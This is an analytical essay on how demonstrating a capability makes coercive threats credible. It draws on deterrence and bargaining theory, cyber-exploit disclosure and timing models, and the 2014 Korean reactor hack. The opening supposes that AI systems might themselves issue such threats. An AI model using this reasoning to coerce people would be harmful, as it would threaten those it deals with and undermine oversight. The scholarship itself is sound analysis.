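# Demonstrating a Dangerous AI Capability to Make a Threat Credible

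## Coercion, demonstrations and when a target gives in

A capability demonstration shows others what an actor can do. For example, a state might test a missile, a criminal group might lock one company's files, or a laboratory might publish evidence that its AI system can break into well-defended networks. Many demonstrations have nothing to do with threats, but some actors hope that others will remember them when a demand arrives later. States, companies, criminal groups and conceivably AI systems can all try this. Whoever receives the demand has to judge how well the demonstration supports the threat. It proves that something was possible once, against one target, but it doesn't show whether the actor could and would do it again, or whether giving in would prevent that.

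Economists and political scientists developed most of the relevant theory during the Cold War and the decade after it, with armies and nuclear weapons in mind. The theory applies fairly well to newer weapons, as long as one distinguishes between a few terms.

### What a threat consists of

Coercion means using a threat of harm to change what another party does. The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished it from brute force in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of a 1966 book. An army can seize a province without any decision by the people who live there, but a kidnapper needs the family to pay. Coercion therefore leaves the victim a choice, and it works best when the coercer never has to inflict the harm. A bargain must also be possible, which means that the victim would rather comply than suffer the harm and the coercer wants compliance more than the victim's pain.

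People easily doubt a harm they have never seen, so a demonstration can make a threat more credible. Schelling wrote that the power to hurt is "often communicated by some performance of it", and one of his examples is the American war with Mexico in 1847. In his account, the Americans never had to spell out what they could do to Mexico City because they had already shelled Vera Cruz for forty-eight hours and then refused a truce that would have let women and children leave. The story is weak evidence about demonstrations because Schelling infers what the Mexican government thought, and because by the time of the settlement the Americans held the capital and could bargain with it.

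Deterrence is coercion that aims to prevent an action, while compellence aims to bring about, stop or undo one. Schelling coined the word "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment* and argued that it is usually harder than deterrence. A deterrer can lay a minefield and wait, but a compeller has to move first, set a deadline, make clear how much is enough, and be able to stop once the other side complies. Very destructive weapons are better suited to deterrence. A deterrer can use a tripwire to threaten damage far out of proportion to what it protects, because nothing goes off if the threat works. But if someone holds up a large bomb and promises to throw it unless the other side moves, nobody believes the threat until the bomb is in the air. Compellers therefore tend to inflict partial harm and keep it up until the victim yields, which makes the demonstration and the threat hard to tell apart.

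Resolve, the willingness to carry out a threat if the target refuses the demand, does not follow from capability. Schelling borrows a character from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, a chemist who walks past the London police with explosives in one pocket and a hand on the detonator. The police keep their distance because they know he has explosives and also believe he would set them off.

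Every threat also needs an assurance, stated or implied, that the target will not be harmed if it complies. "One more step and I shoot" deters only someone who also believes that stopping will keep them alive. In deterrence, the coercer confirms this promise every day that the target complies and goes unharmed. In compellence, the target has to act before it learns whether the coercer will keep the promise, and a coercer who has just won one concession may well demand another. Schelling noted that ordinary blackmailers face the same difficulty.

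### Why a deal usually exists

Political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why states fight when war harms both sides. Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth $30 on average to each state, half of $100 less the $20 cost. Both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31.

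Suppose states A and B dispute stakes worth 1, A would win a war with probability *p*, and the costs of war are *a* to A and *b* to B. A will accept any share above *p − a*, and B will let A have any share below *p + b*. The bargaining range between these values has width *a + b*, so higher costs leave more room for a deal. The result assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that neither side is risk-seeking, and that the parties can divide the stakes finely.

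In most coercion, an attack has drawbacks for the attacker too, if only the risk of reprisal, so there should be some concession that both sides prefer to the attack. Fearon studied what stops them from finding it or sticking to it.

One obstacle is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve. If both states in the example are certain they will win, each values war at $80, so no split of the $100 can satisfy both. They could share what they know, but each gains by exaggerating. In Fearon's model, when a state can make an announcement without losing anything, the other state learns nothing from it and makes the same demand whatever it hears.

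A demonstration can make a threat more credible by giving the target evidence, but an actor may decline to give one if it would weaken the capability. Before Japan went to war with Russia in 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even, provided that Japan attacked at once, and Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. Most historians think that Japan would have settled. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about an untested army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely. The holder of any capability that depends on surprise faces the same problem. It is extreme for perishable cyber capabilities, which lose their effectiveness once the target knows enough to defend against them.

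A commitment problem is a different obstacle, which better information does not remove. It arises when one party cannot make others believe that it will later keep a promise or carry out a threat. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can credibly promise not to. Suppose, in the $100 example, that whoever strikes first wins three times out of four. A surprise attack is then worth $55 to either side, and no split of $100 gives both of them at least $55. Both sides would still prefer some deals to open war, but neither can trust the other to honour one.

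Growth in power causes a similar problem. A state that will be much stronger next year cannot commit today to keeping its demands modest then, so a rival may prefer to fight now. In Fearon's account, the rival fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it expects no future attack. Demonstrating a capability that is still improving might therefore provoke an attack instead of the concession the actor wanted.

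The remaining explanation is that some stakes cannot be divided, such as which of two princes takes a throne. Fearon accepted the logic but doubted that it explains much, because parties can usually add money to the deal, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have done over construction contracts. Powell (2006) argued that these cases are commitment problems, because the rivals could agree to a lottery but the loser might not accept the result.

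### Signals that a bluffer would not send

Even a target that accepts that the capability is real has some reason to doubt that the coercer would carry out the threat, because doing so after a refusal usually leaves the coercer worse off. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Effective Altruism Foundation on conflict involving advanced AI, gives the game-theoretic form of this argument. In a single encounter between fully rational players, the threat has no effect because the other player can work out that the threatener would not follow through after a refusal.

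People do give in to threats, so something must make those threats credible. A coercer who meets many targets can build a record of following through. People also punish others at their own expense, as when players in experiments reject an unfair share of money and leave both sides with nothing. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), the text of a 1959 lecture, Daniel Ellsberg listed four techniques for the coercer: make the commitment irrevocable, stake something that would be forfeited by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational.

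Later theorists described much of this as costly signalling. A costly signal is an act that a bluffer would not imitate because the losses would be too great. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. With a sunk cost, the sender loses something immediately, whatever happens next; mobilising troops is the usual example. With tied hands, the sender loses something only by backing down, like a leader who makes a public vow and would face angry voters after breaking it. In Fearon's model, nobody bluffs with either kind. Leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

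Real signals seem messier than that. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that a state pays for mobilisation whether or not war comes, but mobilising also improves its chances if war does come. When a model includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible again. Dan Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, goes further and argues, mainly from Cold War crises, that states avoid tying their hands at all. He argues that they make commitments they can back out of because they want to be able to avoid the wrong war.

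In *Cheap Threats* (2016), Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues that costly threats succeed more often. By Chamberlain's count, American compellent threats worked 55 per cent of the time during the Cold War and 25 per cent afterwards, when drones, contractors and a volunteer army had made force cheap for the United States. Todd Sechser was not convinced, and responded in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*. The count covers only nineteen cases. Three of the Cold War successes look doubtful on inspection, and without them the earlier rate drops to 27 per cent. Sechser also argued that if force costs so little, an adversary has little reason to doubt that the United States would use it. The same reasoning applies to any cheap means of attack, including cyber tools. A cheap threat is poor evidence of determination, but carrying it out also takes less determination.

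A capability demonstration does not fit neatly into either of Fearon's categories. It can be better proof of capability than any costly signal because, hoaxes aside, an actor who lacks the capability cannot perform the act. It is much weaker proof of resolve, since a test on an empty range gives almost no evidence that the actor would be willing to hit a city. An actor who uses up a scarce tool just to be believed has at least sunk a cost, and one who has attacked a real victim and risked reprisal has shown somewhat more resolve.

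### A decision rule for the target

The rule below is this report's own illustration, not a result from the literature. It puts the pieces together from the target's side. Let *q* be the target's belief, as a probability, that the capability is real, and *H* the harm that an attack could still do. Let *r* be the chance that the coercer attacks if the target refuses, and *s* the chance that it attacks even if the target complies, both on the assumption that the capability is real. Refusing then costs *q × H × r* on average. Complying costs the demand, *D*, for certain, plus *q × H × s*. The target does better by conceding when

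*D < q × H × (r − s)*

Resolve is the target's estimate of *r*, and a good assurance means a low *s*. The difference between *r* and *s* is how much compliance changes the outcome for the target. If they are equal, the target has no reason to meet any demand, however destructive the weapon is.

Take a demand of 30 and a possible harm of 100, in the same units.

| Situation | *q* | *H* | *r* | *s* | *q × H × (r − s)* | Target's choice when *D* = 30 |
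|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any demonstration | 0.2 | 100 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 10 | Refuse |
| After a convincing demonstration | 0.9 | 100 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 45 | Concede |
| The same, but defences then halve the harm | 0.9 | 50 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 22.5 | Refuse |
| The same, but the target trusts the assurance less | 0.9 | 100 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 18 | Refuse |

With these numbers, the demonstration works by raising *q* above 0.6, where the two sides of the rule are equal. The success is fragile, because with *q* at 0.9 the target refuses again if defences remove a little over a third of the harm or if *s* rises above roughly 0.27. Even a target with no doubts, at *q* = 1, should not give up more than 50. To get more than that, the coercer has to work on resolve or assurance, because further proof of capability cannot raise *q* any higher.

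Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, defined the "critical risk" for Soviet planners as the probability of an American first strike at which waiting and launching a nuclear attack look equally good. It equals the gap in value between peace and striking first, divided by the gap between peace and suffering the first strike. Ellsberg used it to question a plan to put unprotected, slow-reacting missiles in Europe. The missiles would have made an American first strike more damaging but would have been unlikely to survive a Soviet one. Soviet planners would then have preferred to strike first at a lower probability of an American attack, and they might also have come to think such an attack more likely. The more frightening weapon could therefore have weakened deterrence, because Soviet planners would have had less reason to think that holding back would keep them safe.

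The rule treats *D* as fixed, but in practice coercers choose their demands. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* models a coercer who makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand without knowing the target's resolve, and finds that more powerful coercers ask for more and so run a greater risk of refusal. Stalin demanded territory and bases from Finland in 1939, believing that the Finns would not dare resist. They refused, and the war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. A demonstration could fail in the same way if a coercer who knows that it has become more believable raises the demand to 50 and loses a concession that it could have had at 30.

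The rule also describes only a single encounter. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in can invite more threats, from the same coercer or from others who hear about the payment, so a demand for $10,000 may cost the target a good deal more than that. The rule can account for this if *D* includes the expected later demands. The same essay suggests that a target might adopt a policy of ignoring any evidence that makes a threat more credible, which is harder to fit into the rule. A demonstration would not sway a target that held to such a policy.

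Writers disagree about which of these quantities a demonstration changes. It normally raises *q* for the capability shown. Some writers expect it also to lower *H*, because the target learns what to defend against. Others hold that an actor who gives up one capability by revealing it can raise *q* for those it keeps hidden, or that an attack on a real victim raises both *q* and *r*. Research on assurance, such as *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, focuses on *s*, which a display of power may change in a way that makes the target less likely to give in.

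## The case that a capability is used up by showing it

Sceptics of cyber coercion base their case on the claim that cyber capabilities are perishable. A threat gives the target a reason to look for the flaw that the attack would exploit, so in the decision rule above, the evidence that raises *q* also lowers *H*.

### The cyber commitment problem

Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, call this the cyber commitment problem. Their premise is that cyber operations depend on deception. The attacker gets in through a flaw the defenders don't know about, or by tricking an employee, and then has to stay unnoticed.

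Suppose the attacker now wants to make a threat. If it says only that it can black out a city, the target has little reason to believe it, because a bluffer could say the same just as easily. The attacker could instead name the system it has entered, describe the method or produce a file from inside, which would make the threat more believable but also show the target where to look. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that a message detailed enough to be convincing also gives the target enough information to patch the flaw or rearrange its defences. They conclude that such capabilities are "better for winning than warning".

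This is a commitment problem because the attacker could safely show its evidence if the target could credibly promise not to act on it, but no target can. Gartzke and Lindsay point out that Japan had the same problem before its war with Russia and again before Pearl Harbor, when a warning would have let the United States disperse the Pacific Fleet. Most military secrets lose some of their value when revealed, but cyber capabilities can lose almost all of it. A zero-day that sells for hundreds of thousands of dollars on the grey market is worth almost nothing after publication.

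An example with invented numbers shows how this trade-off can limit what an attacker can demand. Suppose that a vague threat leaves *q* at 0.2 with a possible harm of 100, and that full disclosure would raise *q* to 1 but let the target remove all of the harm. Suppose also that *q* and the remaining harm change linearly with the share of its evidence the attacker reveals, and that *r − s* stays at 0.5, as in most rows of the earlier table. If the attacker reveals nothing, the target should concede up to 10. If it reveals everything, the target should concede nothing. The attacker does best by revealing three-eighths of its evidence, which gives a *q* of 0.5 and a remaining harm of 62.5, but even then the target should refuse any demand above about 15.6. The attacker would do better if it could find a detail that was convincing but didn't help the target defend itself.

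Nuclear weapons, by contrast, remain a threat after they are revealed. An enemy that knows exactly how many missiles it faces can do little with the knowledge, because no defence stops all of them and a single one could destroy its capital. The Soviet Union kept most military matters secret, yet it paraded missiles through Red Square and let American satellites photograph its bases. Gartzke and Lindsay think this openness helped keep the peace, because both superpowers could see roughly what a war would do without fighting one. But in the Berlin and Cuban crises, each side was still unsure how much the other would risk, even though it knew what the other could do.

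The two kinds of weapon are especially dangerous in combination. A state that had secretly disabled part of a rival's nuclear command system could not say so without losing the advantage. The rival might then press on in a crisis, relying on a deterrent that no longer worked. Gartzke and Lindsay cite CANOPY WING, an American Cold War programme reportedly meant to block Soviet military communications just before an attack. It is known from documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained, and the details are sketchy. The Soviet military would eventually have restored its communications and learned how the attack had worked, so the United States could have used the capability only once and had every reason to keep it secret until then.

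### Other conditions that cyber threats struggle to meet

Exposure is only part of the sceptics' case. Borghard and Lonergan (2017), in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace*, tested cyber threats against the conditions that any coercion has to meet. Erica Lonergan, who published that article as Borghard, returned to those conditions in *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?* (Lonergan and Poznansky, 2023), which lists four: clear communication, credibility, a threatened cost greater than the cost of complying, and assurance.

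A threat is harder to communicate when the target doesn't know who is attacking. Gomez (2018), in *Coercion and Cyberspace*, points out that such a target may not even know which of its actions the attacker wants it to stop. A coercer can get around this by identifying itself, but this invites reprisals. Making the threatened damage large enough is harder, because most cyber operations do limited and reversible harm. A government may therefore fully believe a threat and still prefer the attack to the concession.

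Lonergan and Poznansky give two reasons why cyber threats are less credible. Advance warning can lead to the attacker losing its access. Leaders also often choose cyber tools to avoid the consequences of using force, which a target can read as a lack of resolve. (Sechser's reply about cheap threats applies here too.) Lonergan and Poznansky suggest that reassurance may be the hardest condition to meet in every kind of coercion, not just cyber.

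Gomez, drawing on earlier studies, writes that fewer than 5 per cent of coercive cyber operations have achieved their aims. That figure doesn't separate operations that failed because the target repaired a flaw from those that failed because the damage was too small to matter. Lonergan and Poznansky warn against treating failure as unique to cyberspace, since economic sanctions, bombing and explicit military threats often fail too. They expect governments to keep trying cyber coercion anyway, mostly for lack of better options.

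### When to spend a capability that may not last

If using a capability to make a threat destroys it, its owner still has to decide when to use it. Robert Axelrod studied this general problem in *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), and Axelrod and Iliev (2014) adapted the model to computers in *Timing of cyber conflict*. They compare the choice to handling a double agent. An intelligence service can use the agent to mislead the enemy on some minor matter, and perhaps lose the agent's usefulness for little gain. Or it can wait for an important occasion and risk the enemy discovering the agent first.

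In the model, the owner of a cyber capability knows what is at stake today but only the odds of what will be at stake later. Two probabilities describe the capability:

- Stealth, *S*, is the chance that it will still work in the next period if the owner uses it now.
- Persistence, *P*, is the chance that it will still work in the next period if the owner does not use it now.

The owner picks a threshold, *T*, and uses the capability whenever the current stake, *x*, is at least that high. *G(T)* is the average gain on those occasions, and *w* is the discount rate, the present worth of one unit of gain a period from now. Using the capability brings the gain plus a discounted chance *S* of having it again. Holding back brings only a discounted chance *P* of still having it. Weighting these outcomes by how often each occurs, and solving for the capability's total value, *V*, gives

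*V = Pr(x ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(x ≥ T) × w × (P − S)]*

In one of Axelrod and Iliev's examples, a die roll sets the stake each year, *P* is 0.8, *S* is 0.4 and *w* is 0.9. With a threshold of 3, the owner acts on four of the six faces and gains an average of 4.5 each time. The top of the fraction is then 3, the bottom is 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52, and the capability is worth about 5.77. No other threshold gives a higher value, though 2 comes close.

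| Threshold *T* | Chance of use in a year | Average gain when used | Value *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6/6 | 3.5 | 5.47 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 4.0 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 4/6 | 4.5 | 5.77 |
| 4 | 3/6 | 5.0 | 5.43 |
| 5 | 2/6 | 5.5 | 4.58 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 6.0 | 2.94 |

High persistence favours waiting, because the capability will probably still be there next year. High stealth favours using it sooner. If *S* rose to 0.8 in this example, using the capability would not reduce the chance of having it later, so the owner should use it at every opportunity. Rare but very large stakes also favour waiting. If the six faces of the die stood for stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the best policy would be to wait for stakes of at least 8.

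The same arithmetic can be used to estimate what an owner loses by demonstrating a capability. A demonstrator, unlike a covert attacker, wants the target to understand what happened, so the stealth of a fully revealing demonstration is close to zero. In the die example, an owner who holds back for a year keeps an expected value of 0.9 × 0.8 × 5.77, or about 4.2. A demonstration that taught the target everything would lose that value, so it would have to win a concession worth more than 4.2, which is above the average yearly stake of 3.5.

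Axelrod and Iliev also argue that defenders who have seen only minor attacks should not assume their rivals are incapable of worse, since the rivals may be saving their best tools for a crisis.

One of Axelrod and Iliev's cases involves no computers. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler after a collision near disputed islands. China, which then controlled 97 per cent of the world's rare earth exports, halted shipments, and Japan released the captain within three days. Importing countries then began paying for production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev judge that China had used up a capability with high persistence and very low stealth for a fairly small gain. Their claim that China could no longer coerce in this way went too far. When China restricted exports of several rare earths in 2025, manufacturers abroad soon ran short, because importers had still not removed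 the weakness they had learned about fifteen years earlier.

A commentary published on a University of Kent blog complained that the model's users have to guess some probabilities and then "measure some unmeasurables". That is a fair objection to using the model to calculate exact results, but the directions of the effects don't depend on exact inputs. A more serious limitation for coercion is that the target never makes a choice in the model. Axelrod and Iliev themselves suggested that a game between two sides would be richer.

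### The threat to South Korea's reactors

Sceptics can point to the December 2014 threat against Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power, the state-run company whose 23 reactors supplied about a third of South Korea's electricity. On 9 December, staff at the Wolsong plant found emails carrying malware that could destroy data. *The Reality and Response of Cyber Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (Lee and Lim, 2016) reports that the malware damaged some computers but did not disrupt the reactors, and that the company kept the incident quiet.

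Six days later the attacker went public, posing as an anti-nuclear activist, and posted the proof online in instalments. 38 North's *Revisiting the 2014 Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power Hack* (2024) lists personal information on 10,000 employees, reactor blueprints, manuals and electricity charts among the leaked material. The attacker demanded that the company shut three reactors by Christmas. Otherwise, The Cipher Brief reports, the attacker threatened to release 100,000 more pages and carry out "secondary destruction". The attacker also made a vague demand for $10 billion.

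South Korea did not give in. The company rehearsed its response to a cyber attack in a two-day drill on simulators, its spokesman said in The New Economy's *South Korean nuclear plant hack leads to cyber-attack drills*. President Park Geun-hye ordered safety inspections of infrastructure across the country. On Christmas Eve the government and the company carried out an emergency security check and locked down the plants, and Christmas passed without an attack on the reactors. *The Political Economy of Ransomware* (Jun, 2021) uses the episode to illustrate the cyber commitment problem, because the threat prompted the lockdown, the drills and round-the-clock monitoring.

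I would be easy to overstate how well the case fits, though.

The outcome matches the theory, but several of the details don't. The leaked documents were evidence of theft, not of control over a reactor. Prosecutors counted 94 leaked items, most of them training material. According to The Korea Herald, prosecutors found that the hackers had taken the items from email accounts and online communities used by current and former staff, without directly entering the company's network.

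It is also unclear whether the attacker had a destructive capability to lose. The Cipher Brief calls the affair "a well-staged bluff", partly because the malware was aimed at the company's headquarters and not at the reactors. *S.Korea accuses North of cyber-attacks on nuclear plants* (2015) reports that South Korean investigators instead concluded that North Korean hackers had tried to make the reactors malfunction but had failed to break into the control system. North Korea denied any involvement. Lee and Lim think that the attacker turned to publicity after the email attack failed. Whether the public threat was a bluff or followed a failed attack, it probably didn't use up a working means of attack.

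It is also hard to attribute the company's defences to the threat. The company had begun separating its networks in 2013, after earlier North Korean attacks on banks and broadcasters. Lee and Lim report that an internal audit in early 2015 still found 77 violations of the separation policy, so two weeks of alarm had not closed every gap. The attacker posted more files and demanded money in March 2015, and Lee and Lim count nine incidents of leaks and accompanying threats by August. The case is therefore rather weak evidence that disclosing a real capability destroys it. It is decent evidence that a target can let a deadline pass when the attacker has proved a different capability from the one it threatens to use.

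### Time to repair, and how many capabilities remain

The sceptics' argument depends on the target finding and fixing the flaw before the attacker acts, which it often can't do. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study in which about 30 per cent of disclosed vulnerabilities still had no patch after a month. Gartzke and Lindsay allow that an attacker might have planted devices in hardware that the target can't reach in time, and they accept that ransomware can work, since encryption does its harm before the demand arrives. In the earlier illustration, if full disclosure let the target remove only a quarter of the harm in time, the largest concession worth making would rise from about 15.6 to 37.5.

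The argument also assumes that the actor has so few other capabilities that losing one matters. Axelrod and Iliev report more than 400 serious flaws found in the Firefox browser and more than 800 in Chrome over three years, and AI systems that find flaws could increase the supply or help defenders reduce it. But attacking a particular power station may take several flaws, inside help and years of preparation. The importance of losing one capability therefore depends on how many working ones the actor would have left. An actor with enough of them might even disclose a zero-day deliberately, as contributors to War on the Rocks have proposed.

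## The case that giving up one capability can prove there are more

In *Swaggering in Cyberspace*, Neuman and Poznansky (2016) proposed that a state could coerce another by deliberately disclosing a zero-day. They accept that the state loses whatever capability it reveals, but they answer the cyber commitment problem by arguing that the threat can rest on the capabilities it keeps. Poznansky later co-wrote the more sceptical article with Lonergan.

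In their scenario, one state sends a private message to the leaders of another. The message contains a demand and details of a flaw that the target had not found in its own systems, perhaps with directions to the faulty code. The sender has not attacked anything, and the target is free to repair the flaw.

Neuman and Poznansky expect the message to work in three ways. The target learns how sophisticated the sender is, and can infer that the sender's remaining tools are at least as damaging as the one it gave up. The sender also shows resolve by accepting a sunk cost, since the tool it gave up took time and skill to prepare. And the choice of flaw shows how much the sender cares about the dispute, since a flaw that lets it cut a region's power and water is worth more than one that lets it block a database.

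In the decision rule, *H* then stands for the harm that the hidden capabilities could do, and *q* for the target's belief that they exist. Repairing the revealed flaw does not necessarily reduce either. Secrecy also makes it easier for the target's government to give in, because it avoids public humiliation and its citizens have suffered nothing that would push it to retaliate.

Neuman and Poznansky acknowledge that the tactic has limits. Only a state with a large and varied arsenal can bear the loss of the capability it reveals. Revealing one flaw may expose others, because several operations can depend on the same way in. The target may misread the message. Cyber attacks also may not hurt enough to win anything important. The United States, for example, would not give up Hawaii to avoid a blackout.

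Their inference about the remaining tools is weaker than they suggest. It makes sense if the sender gives up its least valuable tool first. But they also argue that revealing a very powerful flaw should impress the target most, because states probably don't have many of those. If so, a sender that reveals one shows that it cares a great deal, but also uses up a good part of what made it dangerous. They give no example of a state that tried this.

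Bargaining theory offers some support. *Signaling strength with handicaps* (2022) models a crisis in which a state can deliberately make itself worse at fighting. Strong states can reduce the risk of war this way without lowering their demands, because they fight better with a handicap than weak states do. Similarly, disclosing a flaw should prove that an actor has other capabilities only if the loss would hurt an actor with many others less than an actor with none.

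### How much one disclosure should change the target's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far a target's belief should move. The target starts with some odds that the actor has an arsenal. It then multiplies them by the ratio between how often actors with an arsenal would make such a disclosure and how often actors without one would:

*odds after = odds before × P(disclosure | arsenal) / P(disclosure | no arsenal)*

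In an example with invented numbers, a target starts at even odds that an actor has an arsenal of flaws. Actors with an arsenal disclose a flaw 60 per cent of the time, and bluffers, who have only one flaw, do so 10 per cent of the time. Disclosure is therefore 6 times as likely from an actor with an arsenal, and a target that sees one should be about 86 per cent sure that there is an arsenal. If bluffers disclose 50 per cent of the time, the ratio falls to 1.2 and the target should be only about 55 per cent sure.

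| Belief at the start | Actors with an arsenal disclose | Bluffers disclose | Belief after a disclosure | Belief if nothing is disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 67% | 47% |
| 10% | 60% | 10% | 40% | 5% |

The difference can decide whether the target gives in. Suppose the hidden arsenal could do a harm of 100 and *r − s* is 0.5. Before the disclosure, the target should concede up to 25. Afterwards, it should concede up to about 43 if bluffers rarely disclose, but only about 27 if they often do. A demand of 30 therefore succeeds in the first case and fails in the second, even though the target received the same message.

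How often bluffers disclose depends on what they stand to gain. In the die example from Axelrod and Iliev's model, an owner who revealed its only capability gave up about 4.2. Suppose that an owner with several similar capabilities gives up only 1. If the target were sure to concede something worth 3, only the owner with spares would gain by disclosing. If the concession were worth 10, a bluffer would gain too, and the target should expect bluffers to try. A disclosure is therefore better evidence of an arsenal when the accompanying demand is small compared with what the actor gave up, which makes it less useful to a coercer who wants something big.

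The third row of the table covers actors who prefer to hide their strength. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* shows why they might. A strong state in a crisis wants its opponent to know it is strong, to get a better deal, but if war comes it would rather have the opponent believe it is weak. In Slantchev's model, a strong state may therefore pretend to be weak while it bargains. If most strong actors do this, a target that sees no disclosure learns very little, and its belief that the actor is strong falls only from 50 to 47 per cent.

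A second disclosure shows that someone had more than one flaw to give up, but it doesn't prove that there is a third. For example, the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki were the only two in existence, with one more nearly ready, according to Brodie's *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons*. Anyone who inferred a large stockpile from two explosions in four days was wrong at the time, though the United States could build more.

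### What states choose to reveal

Governments had to choose between hiding and showing their weapons long before cyber weapons existed. Bernard Brodie, an early American nuclear strategist, advised that a state should almost never show off a weapon the enemy can quickly counter, but can readily show one that is hard to counter, such as a long-range rocket. He allowed an exception that matters for coercion, in which an aggressor might reveal a weapon the victim could counter with a little time, and demand a concession before the victim has that time. Brodie found few historical examples, and thought the military's dislike of displaying its secrets might be one reason.

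In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) developed a fuller account for long peacetime rivalries, in which a state has years to benefit politically from being thought strong. They argue that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it is less unique, meaning they could get the same advantage in some other way if they lost it, and when the adversary would struggle to counter it.

Green and Long's earlier essay, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), gives an example at each extreme. The United States kept CANOPY WING secret because it had no substitute and the Soviet Union could probably have countered it easily. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about the attack. The United States had other ways to listen, and changing procedures and encryption would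 have been expensive for the Soviet Union, whose air defence forces were likely to resist a major overhaul.

Green and Long's main example is the American effort to track Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. The United States tracked them very successfully in the 1960s but kept this secret, fearing that the Soviet navy would build quieter submarines. A spy ring eventually told the Soviets, who did build quieter submarines, and the United States needed years to regain some of its lost tracking ability.

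The choice changed during the Cold War. *Article Review 145* (Holmes 2020), a review of Green and Long's article, describes how Soviet submarines at first had to sail fairly close to the American coast because their missiles had short ranges. Later missiles flew further and Western tracking improved, so the submarines stayed in defended waters near home. Each of these developments gave both governments a reason to reconsider what to reveal.

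The United States could also make its intentions known without explaining its methods. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that official American statements since 1970 would have led a reasonable analyst to expect attacks on Soviet ballistic missile submarines in a war. But it also suggested that Soviet planners might have assumed this anyway, so it's hard to know how much the statements changed their expectations.

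Green and Long's two variables explain when a state will reveal a capability, but they have different implications for what the target should conclude. An actor that reveals a capability because it has substitutes does have more in reserve, while one that reveals it because the target can't respond in time may have nothing else. The target can partly tell these cases apart because it knows how fast it can make repairs. If it could fix a flaw within days and the actor must have known this, the disclosure is better evidence that the actor had other capabilities.

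### Showing the effect and hiding the method

Some actors avoid the trade-off by proving that a capability works without revealing how it works. Holmes argues that a navy could keep the technical data on its missiles and sensors secret and still convince rivals that it can hit ships from hundreds of miles away. Such evidence raises *q* and barely changes *H*.

Green and Long think the United States did something like this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. It let the Soviet Union learn that the technology worked but fed it misleading details about how. In 1988 the CIA reported that knowledge of stealth was helping Moscow anticipate future threats, but that the agency had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter them. This account relies partly on the recollections of someone who helped run the deception, and Green and Long say only that the operation may have strengthened deterrence.

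This is harder with a software flaw, for the reasons Gartzke and Lindsay gave. Neuman and Poznansky's tactic avoids the difficulty by giving up the method completely and basing the threat on other capabilities.

Deception can also make later, real disclosures harder to believe, a risk its advocates tend to underrate. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, recommends that the United States sometimes hint at capabilities that do not exist, or reveal abandoned projects so that rivals waste money on countermeasures. This might work if the aim is to make a rival spend. But each exposed trick gives the rival a reason to assume that bluffers are common (the move from the first row of the table to the second), which would do harm if the United States later wanted the rival to believe a real disclosure. Lewis (1989), in *Getting More Deterrence out of Deliberate Capability Revelation*, a study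 for the US Air Force, warned against becoming known as a "habitual manipulator".

Disclosure may also help others acquire the capability. David Allison and Stephen Herzog raised this risk of diffusion in their published exchange with Green and Long, *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (2020). Brodie called the atomic bomb's existence the most important single secret about it, and thought Hiroshima immediately made Soviet leaders intensely want to copy it. Revealing a weapon can therefore harm the country that has it, even if no one can counter the weapon. If the capability exploits a software flaw, the target might use that flaw against others who have not repaired it, possibly including the country that disclosed it.

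### Whether the target notices and draws the right conclusion

Green and Long wrote about rivalries that last for decades, but a coercer usually wants an answer within days or weeks. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, used a formal model to study crises between major powers. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, published their work in December 2024. They found three situations in which a state might sensibly reveal a secret capability:

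- It is much stronger than its rival realises, and can reveal the capability as a substitute for more direct military pressure.
- The two sides are about equal and the rival is taking reckless risks, so a surprise might make its leaders reconsider.
- Its forces have performed badly in some other war, and it wants to compensate for the damage to its reputation. Jensen and colleagues expect Russia to display new weapons for this reason after its losses in Ukraine.

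The model depends on the rival seeing the new capability, understanding it and revising its estimate of the military balance. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that this takes good intelligence about the rival's leaders, and diplomacy to make sure the signal arrives. In the third situation, a state that wants to distract attention from its weakness also has a strong motive to exaggerate, so a rival that recognises the motive should discount what it sees.

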